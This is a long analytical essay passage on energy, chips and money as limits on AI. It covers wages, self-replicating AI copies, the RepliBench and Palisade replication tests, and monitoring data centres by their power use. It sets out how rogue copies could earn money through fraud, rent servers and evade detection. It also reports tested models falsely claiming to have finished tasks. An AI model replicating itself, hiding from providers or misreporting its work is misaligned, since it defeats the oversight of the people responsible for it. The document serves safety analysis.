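A human body needs about 2.4 kWh of food energy a day. In the last two rows, a full day's pay would buy less than half of that, even if food cost no more per kilowatt-hour than electricity. In practice, farming also takes land, fertiliser and fuel, which AI's owners might want for power plants and data centres.

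The last row doesn't depend on the price of electricity because, if energy is the only cost, an hour's pay buys exactly the energy the AI needs to do the same work. Eight hours' pay would feed one person only if the AI used at least 300 Wh to do an hour of human work, which is more than GLM 5.2 needs even when compared with experts who use AI. Every improvement in AI's energy efficiency would lower wages further, measured in energy. Restrepo's model can't show this effect because it doesn't include separate prices for the food and fuel that people need.

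AI's owners could afford to outbid households for electricity. By Zeinali and colleagues' figures, GLM 5.2's work is worth about $600 per kilowatt-hour after paying for the server, over 7,000 times the 8-cent price of electricity. When compared with experts who use AI, its work is still worth about $180 per kilowatt-hour. But a company can use only as much electricity as its chips can draw. AI-focused data centres used an average of 18 gigawatts in 2025, while eight billion people consume roughly 800 gigawatts as food.

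Smith thinks chips will probably stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. This is weak evidence, because newer factories also produce far more computing power. A better reason to expect scarcity is that the supply of computing power is still small, though it is growing quickly. Competition for food and fuel would become widespread only if AI used far more energy than it seems to need to replace existing office work.

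Governments could also step in before people went hungry. Smith suggests taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy and land data centres can use, and expects most governments to do something like this. But Smith also describes cases where governments failed to step in. In India in the late 1800s, for example, growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

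In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages could fall below what a person needs to live, but expect most people to be much better off anyway because income from investments, property and government payments would grow with the economy. They think AI could do for everyone what migrant workers do for the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay the average adult over $150,000 a year from the age of 18. They have a stake in this future, since their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work as soon as possible.

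Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on who has a claim to the new wealth. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. They don't say how people in poorer countries would get a share if the data centres and their owners were elsewhere. They also don't discuss energy or land prices. A payment of $150,000 would be worth much less if AI had driven up the price of food and fuel, so their case is strongest if energy supply grows along with AI.

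## Power, chips and money as limits on self-replicating AI

An AI system that ran copies of itself without its developer's help or permission would need accelerators, memory for its weights, electricity, repairs and an income. Electricity would be one of the cheapest items. The cost of renting chips would limit a small population of copies, and the world's supply of chips would limit a large one. To do without people, AI systems would also have to run the power plants, mines and factories that keep chips working and produce replacements.

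### What one copy needs

Copying a language model takes few resources. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a model could reproduce. Copying the weights file is exact and requires only a file transfer, which takes about an hour and a half for a 700-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training a new model on the old one's output transfers only part of the old model's knowledge and takes billions of tokens and days of GPU time, even for a model with 0.6 billion weights, so a capable model would copy its weights file instead.

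Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2, the open-weight model from the GDPval tests, on eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, because the model didn't fit on eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At 119 Wh per 23-minute attempt, with twenty attempts running at once, the server drew about 6 kilowatts (kW). Adding idle machines and cooling in Google's proportions would raise this to around 7.4 kW, or 9.6 kW if the chips ran at full power. The table uses a round 10 kW.

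| Cost of running eight H200s for a day | |
|---|---|
| Electricity, 240 kWh at 8 cents | $19 |
| Chips bought for $30,000 each and used for five years | $131 |
| Rent, at $3 per chip per hour | $576 |
| Rent implied by Zeinali and colleagues' costs | up to $2,400 |

The purchase price is for an H100 in 2023, and the $3 rent is an assumption near the low end. The last row assumes that all twenty places on the server were always in use, so the true rent was probably lower. Even so, rent costs 30 to 125 times as much as electricity, so free power would save an AI system very little.

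This server needs as much energy as 100 human bodies. Divided among twenty agents, that is five people's worth each.

### Lone copies and home computers

A lone agent needs the same server as twenty, because the weights take up the same amount of memory. At $3 per chip per hour, twenty agents cost $1.20 an hour each, while a lone agent costs $24. The lone agent would generate tokens faster, which would offset part of the difference, but it would lose most of the benefit of batching.

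This creates a trade-off for any AI system trying to keep running. Running many agents on each server is cheap, but turning off a server stops every agent on it. Spreading the agents over many servers makes them harder to stop but much more expensive to run. An agent could also use a model that a company already hosts and copy only its own instructions and records. It would benefit from the company's batching, but the company could close its account.

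Small models can run on home computers. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*. The card drew between 63 and 130 watts on average while answering. The smallest model used 0.27 joules per token, and a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen used 2.48 joules. The Qwen figure is 16 times what a busy B200 uses per token for a model more than four times as large, because the B200 processes requests from many users in one batch, while the home card serves only one user.

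Running that Qwen model all day would take about 2.9 kWh, slightly more than a human body uses, and cost 23 cents at the same electricity price. But models of this size may not be capable enough to maintain themselves. Hintze asked models to write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce that program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights, but none of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it would barely fit on the card that Zähl and colleagues used.

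### Whether a copy could pay its way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the condition for an AI agent to support itself. Over any chosen period, its expected revenue *R* has to cover its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

The last term covers failed attempts, which use computing time without earning anything.

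Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can meet this condition for long in realistic conditions. They cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, and a separate report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. Running at $1 an hour costs $168 a week, so an agent with that cost and that income would barely break even. The same $200 would rent eight H200s for about eight hours. In a 2025 test they cite, leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though newer models do better.

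Even a much better agent might not cover its costs through ordinary work. Anyone can run an open model such as GLM 5.2, so a self-replicating copy would compete with companies that serve the same model in large batches and sell its output at close to cost. Customers would compare its prices with those of other AI services, so the high wages of human experts would do little to raise what it could charge. To make a profit, it would need work that those companies can't or won't do.

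To grow, a population also has to start new copies faster than people shut them down. Qu and colleagues write this as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where each λ is a rate. If new copies have to be paid for out of earnings, the first rate depends on profit:

λ(spawn) = daily profit / cost of starting a copy

Suppose each new server starts with a month's rent in reserve. A server that earns twice its rent can pay for another one every 30 days. A server that earns only 10% more than its rent needs 300 days, and the population shrinks if providers find and close servers faster than that. Low profits would give providers much more time to respond.

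### METR's rogue replication analysis

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. One of its main inputs was the market for business email compromise, fraud in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. METR estimated that AI agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thought gaming graphics cards made up about 10% of the computing power available for inference.

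The table shows what $200 million a year would rent at the prices above.

| Model and rent | Computers | Agents at once | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 at $3 per chip per hour | 950 servers | 19,000 | 9.5 MW |
| GLM 5.2 at the highest rent above | 230 servers | 4,600 | 2.3 MW |
| A 27-billion-weight model on one H100, at $3 an hour | 7,600 chips | at least 7,600 | 9 MW |

All of these populations would use less than 1% of the power of the largest AI data centre. A shortage of money would stop their growth long before a shortage of electricity did. The 5% share is an assumption, though, and probably the weakest part of the estimate, because human criminals can use the same models, and banks and companies would respond to a sudden rise in fraud.

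### Tests of replication

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the most detailed sets of replication tests. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computers, setting up a working copy, and keeping it running. AISI tested seven leading models in closed environments, simulating outside services where possible. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of such groups fell to 9.

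The models did well at renting suitable computers and sending cryptocurrency. They all failed a test that required them to pass an identity check. They also had trouble getting past realistic protections on weights and setting up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation. Others claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise as image generation improved.

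AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, while two models exceeded 60% on them by summer 2025. The later steps, setting up copies and keeping them running, remained the hardest. A real attempt would have to complete all four steps in turn, so a model with an independent 60% chance at each would succeed only 13% of the time.

The tests are more useful for ruling replication out than for predicting it. A model that can't do the separate steps probably can't complete the whole process, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), also measured whether copies persist and work on different computers, and found significant obstacles, including models' failure to retain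 context.

In May 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that three Qwen models, with 27 to 122 billion weights, each broke into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of itself there, including the weights and the software to run them. The copies then did the same to new targets. The researchers believe this is the first time a model has done all of this without help.

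The smallest of the three, Qwen3.6-27B, used 44 Wh per GDPval attempt on a single H100. A model that can copy itself and do some professional work therefore fits on one 700-watt chip. But the experiment tested only copying, not whether the copies could have paid for their computers or kept running once the owners noticed them.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to a resource limit. Agents have to keep a service running while an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of it to free up computers. The test measures whether the agents respond by copying themselves and whether they ignore quotas.

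### Hiding a few copies or a million

Hintze expects the covert spread of a current model to be easy to detect because models are so large. This is convincing for a large model running in an unusual place, such as a home. A server that draws 10 kW uses about eight times as much electricity as an average American household. A single H100 draws 1.2 kW, including its share of other equipment, and would double the household's use. A gaming card running a small model would add only about a tenth.

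The argument is much weaker for rented servers. A one-gigawatt data centre can power 100,000 servers of this size, and its owner expects customers to keep them busy, so power readings alone can't distinguish an AI system that rents its own server from any other customer. The provider would have to check who is paying or what the server is doing. Identity checks are therefore more useful than electricity meters for finding small populations of self-replicating AI, and the models that AISI tested in 2025 couldn't pass these checks.

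Large populations of agents would be harder to sustain. Two million agents running GLM 5.2 would need 100,000 servers and a gigawatt of power, about 3% of what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 require. Renting the servers would cost $21 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the agents spread their orders among many accounts, they would compete with the largest AI companies for scarce chips. Providers could also switch off any server they identified as running the agents.

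The need for power and chips is a strong obstacle to running millions of hidden agents on large models, but a very weak one to running a few thousand. Even if most copies were easy to stop, finding all of them could be hard. The obstacle also weakens as software improves, because the same chips can then run more agents.

### What independence from people would take

In all of these cases, people would still run the power grid and make the chips. In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defined an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. At first it might fit more copies onto existing chips by making its models smaller. Later it would need robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power plants.

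AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and replace their broken parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step. If GPUs lasted six years on average and failed at a steady rate, half would fail within about four years.

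Electricity is probably easier for a self-replicating AI to secure than chips. An AI system on one H100 could run off-grid with about 6 kW of solar panels and enough batteries for nights and cloudy days, assuming the panels average a fifth of their rated output. A few robots might keep such a system running for years with scavenged parts. It could grow as long as there were chips left to scavenge, but sustained growth would require making new ones.

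### How fast machines could build machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages through which automated industry might grow. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that with current physical technology the factories could double about once a year at first, and then faster. Davidson and Hadshar call the third stage, which relies on tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks, very speculative.

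Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage using US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each one held. Binder replaced human labour with robots and chips, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested its output. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

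Growth would start more slowly, because few of the robots and automated factories exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in two more. If the economy avoided fossil fuels, the eventual doubling time would be closer to two years than one. The need for power would therefore slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

Broad industry data can miss shortages of particular parts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The most immediate limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most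 Western countries.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years, which looks too high for humanoids unless gear production grows unusually fast, though other kinds of robot may need fewer of these gears. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots, so their estimates may be too low for later years.

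Computing for the robots would take more energy than the brains of the workers they replaced. If each of ten million robots needed a whole H100 to control it, the chips and the rest of their data centres would draw 12 gigawatts, compared with 0.2 gigawatts for ten million human brains. But 12 gigawatts is less than half of the AI capacity sold by the end of 2025, so an economy that was already building millions of robots could manage it.

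In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether suitable robots are close. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence. Lee thinks their hands are also far behind human ones, and that robots break too often and cost too much to repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't much use, however cheaply it can be made. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more practical robots.

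Lee may have overestimated the manufacturing time. If factories were making 7.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and production then doubled every year, they would make another 100 million by some time in 2034. The objection about repairs is stronger. If each robot lasted only a year, keeping 100 million in service would take 100 million new ones a year, even if the fleet didn't grow.

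Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. Much of what chip-factory workers know about particular machines isn't written down, and Lee thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the industry without those workers. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

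Binder argues that people can do the tasks that machines can't. If one task in twenty still needs a human, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This is a good argument for rapid growth, but it doesn't apply to an AI population that has to survive without people, because even one missing step could eventually stop chip production. Lee thinks an economy run by AI would still need tens of millions of people for scattered jobs such as mining and repairing cables, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

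Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. With yearly doubling, Cotra's date would be possible only if capable, durable robots arrived within the next few years, and factory data from 2017 can't show whether they will.

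## What would change if AI matched the brain's efficiency

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, whereas a machine that matched a person's abilities on 20 watts could run unnoticed. This would matter sooner if the improvement came from a better algorithm than from better chips, because the algorithm could run immediately on existing chips, while manufacturers would need years to replace the world's chips.

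### Finding data centres by their power use

A rack of AI servers can draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands beside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group looks for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. It then estimates the power of the computers inside:

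computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The capacity of each cooling unit can be estimated from the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which implies 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same capacity. Permits can also show how many diesel generators are planned, because generators pollute the air and developers usually have to report the number to local authorities.

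The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

In November 2025 the database covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. The estimate for early December is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

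### Power monitoring in agreements on AI

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would use signs of electricity consumption to find undeclared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that transmission lines are visible from space and that countries can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would combine satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. A government might still hide a large site by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

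*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of such an agreement to fail as dangerous AI came to need less computing. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Hardware as efficient as the brain could do the work of one H100 on 20 watts, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 as the largest site, at 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At the brain's efficiency, the same computing power would need only about 30 MW, and a site a third as large could escape notice.

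Monitoring power use will become less effective well before AI matches the brain's efficiency. Grok 4's final training run used 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 2.8 years at a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and training methods 2.8 times, a 10 MW site could train an equally good model in 100 days within two years of Grok 4's release. Repeating the experiments used to develop the model as well would delay this to about three years after release. Leading models at that time would still need much larger sites.

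### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of installed chips large enough that a more efficient algorithm could at once run very many AI systems on it. At 20 watts each, the 30 GW needed for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for

30,000,000,000 W / 20 W = 1.5 billion brains

This is only an illustration, because no algorithm can change how much energy an H100 uses to multiply two numbers. A more realistic estimate starts from what the chips can do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Each can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, so together they could do the arithmetic of about 20 million brains.

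Memory would run out first. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the chips have about 1.6 million terabytes in total. If each system needed 59 terabytes, Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the brain, the chips could hold only about 27,000 systems. Identical copies could share one set of weights, as batched requests from different users do now. But if each copy kept learning from its own experience, as people do, it would need separate storage for what it learned.

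### Byrnes's argument that a gaming computer would be enough

Steven Byrnes, who argued with Cannell about wires, thinks human-level AI will eventually need very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he defines "human-level" as able to invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such a system at human speed, assuming developers had already spent a few years refining the algorithm.

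Byrnes uses Carlsmith's mechanistic method but chooses lower values, with at most 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second and one FLOP for each. He also expects that writing the brain's learning algorithm directly for a chip, instead of simulating neurons, would reduce the compute needed further, perhaps 100-fold. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very cautious upper bound on the compute needed to match the brain, a figure close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

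Byrnes's memory estimate is more surprising. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in an LLM, and that this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes, but he kept his headline probability.

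Byrnes (2025) extends the argument to training in *Foom & Doom 1*. He predicts that a brain-like system could learn from scratch with less than a thousandth (about 2 × 10²² FLOP) of the computation that went into GPT-4. Ten H100s at peak speed could do 2 × 10²² FLOP in 23 days. They would use about 4 MWh, close to the 3.5 MWh that a brain uses in twenty years.

If this is right, limits on power and chips would give little protection. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known, and he considers knowing where the giant data centres are "only marginally helpful". He also expects very little warning. He thinks it might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years to get from the first impressive results to an AI far better than people at almost everything.

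The scenario could happen even if chips remained less efficient than the brain. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, over twenty times what a brain uses, and no satellite could detect it.

### Objections to Byrnes

New AI abilities have usually appeared first in large models trained on large clusters, and only later in small ones. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a brain-like method to follow the same pattern, because its first versions would be inefficient and developers with big clusters would get useful results from them first. The commenter thinks someone will automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes replies that the method won't look impressive until it is nearly complete, because it won't learn by imitating human text as LLMs do.

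The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but weak evidence that it would be easy to find. Byrnes concedes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't revealed how the cortex works. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggests that either answer might look simple in hindsight. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. AI could also help find a brain-like algorithm, which makes that search look less daunting. The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that LLMs will remain ordinary research tools, and so against his view that a different kind of AI has to come first.

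The most concrete objection is that GPUs can't move data fast enough, which is why Cannell thinks training would take about a thousand of them. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain's synapses handle 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes over 30 years of learning. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so a thousand of them would need almost a year to read even the lower amount. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post adds that GPUs reach their rated speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's activity is sparse.

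These objections suggest that a single gaming card is too optimistic an estimate. They do less to show that oversight based on power use would work, because a thousand H100s draw only 1 to 2 MW, including their share of the data centre's overhead, well below what satellites can reliably find.

### Stiefel and Coggan's argument that superintelligence needs too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion, that present chips use far too much energy for AI to surpass humanity. They estimate the power it would need as

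E(ASI) = E(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

where *f* is the number of times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, *G* the number of people the AI has to outdo, and *s* the margin by which it outdoes them. They set the brain's power at 12 watts, *G* at 8 billion and *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³, a value taken from the Blue Brain Project. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Their figure for the energy needed to simulate a second of human thought implies a value of *f* about four times lower. With *f* at 2.7 × 10¹³, a superintelligence would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the sun's output, and an AI that outdid a single person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800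 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but insist that it must do as much computation. They allow that leaving out biological detail could cut the power needed by at most a factor of a thousand. A cut that large would bring the estimate for one person's brain below American generating capacity, but they still describe the problem as unsolved.

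Measurements of working AI give much lower values of *f*. With cooling included, GLM 5.2 used about two to four times as much energy per successful GDPval task as an expert's brain. The last two rows of the table assume a 20-watt brain.

| Basis for *f* | *f* | Power to outdo one person threefold | Power to outdo 8 billion people threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
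| H100 and its data centre, per operation | 90 | 5,400 W | 43 × 10¹² W |
| GLM 5.2, per successful task | 2 to 4 | 110–230 W | 0.9–1.9 × 10¹² W |

The bottom-right figure is still around a quarter to half of the world's average electricity output. But an AI wouldn't have to repeat the work of every living person to surpass human science. At 230 watts each, a million such systems would need 230 MW, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 draws.

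Stiefel and Coggan would probably answer that office tasks don't test the highest human abilities, and that success in a limited domain doesn't count. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss on those grounds. All the world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, less than a ten-thousandth of the power the equation gives for outdoing even one person. Epoch AI's failed attempts to replace its own employees show that no AI yet has the full range of human abilities, so nobody knows the value of *f* for a superintelligence. But there is no longer a good reason to base it on a detailed simulation of brain tissue.

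### Sudden and gradual change

AI's energy use per task is already approaching the brain's, but few of these consequences have followed. GLM 5.2 uses so little energy per task only because its 6-kilowatt server runs twenty agents at once, whereas a brain is efficient on its own. Oversight and replication depend more on how small a machine can run a capable system than on how much energy each task takes.

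If that machine shrinks gradually, governments can move from monitoring power use to tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work even for small quantities of chips, because the supply chain has so few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A sudden improvement in algorithms would leave no time for this, since the new algorithms would run on chips already sold. Hundreds of thousands to millions of those chips have no publicly known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave gaming cards out of their analysis, which are the chips that matter most if Byrnes is right.

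Greater efficiency doesn't by itself weaken the largest companies. If everyone's systems needed 20 watts, a company with a gigawatt site could still run millions of times as many as a hobbyist. Byrnes doubts that this advantage would keep people safe, because a single system able to design a pandemic would be dangerous however many better ones existed. After a sudden breakthrough, a company that kept the algorithm secret could run it on all its chips before rivals understood what had happened, while publishing it would put it within reach of thousands of groups. Byrnes thinks such a company could use its head start to proceed more carefully, but would gain months at best.

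Replication would become much cheaper in either case. Renting eight H200s to run a copy of GLM 5.2 costs at least $576 a day. An RTX 4090 running all day uses about 11 kWh, which costs 86 cents and adds over a third to an average American household's electricity use. A 20-watt machine would use 4 cents of electricity a day, adding less than 2% to the household's use, and would run on about 100 watts of solar panels with a battery.

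How far such copies could spread would depend partly on how many opportunities others had left unexploited, such as chips that are neither secured nor already in use by another AI. Byrnes calls these opportunities "free energy". Gradual progress would give companies time to secure their computers and run other AI systems on them. After a sudden breakthrough, most of those opportunities would still be open to the first system to escape.
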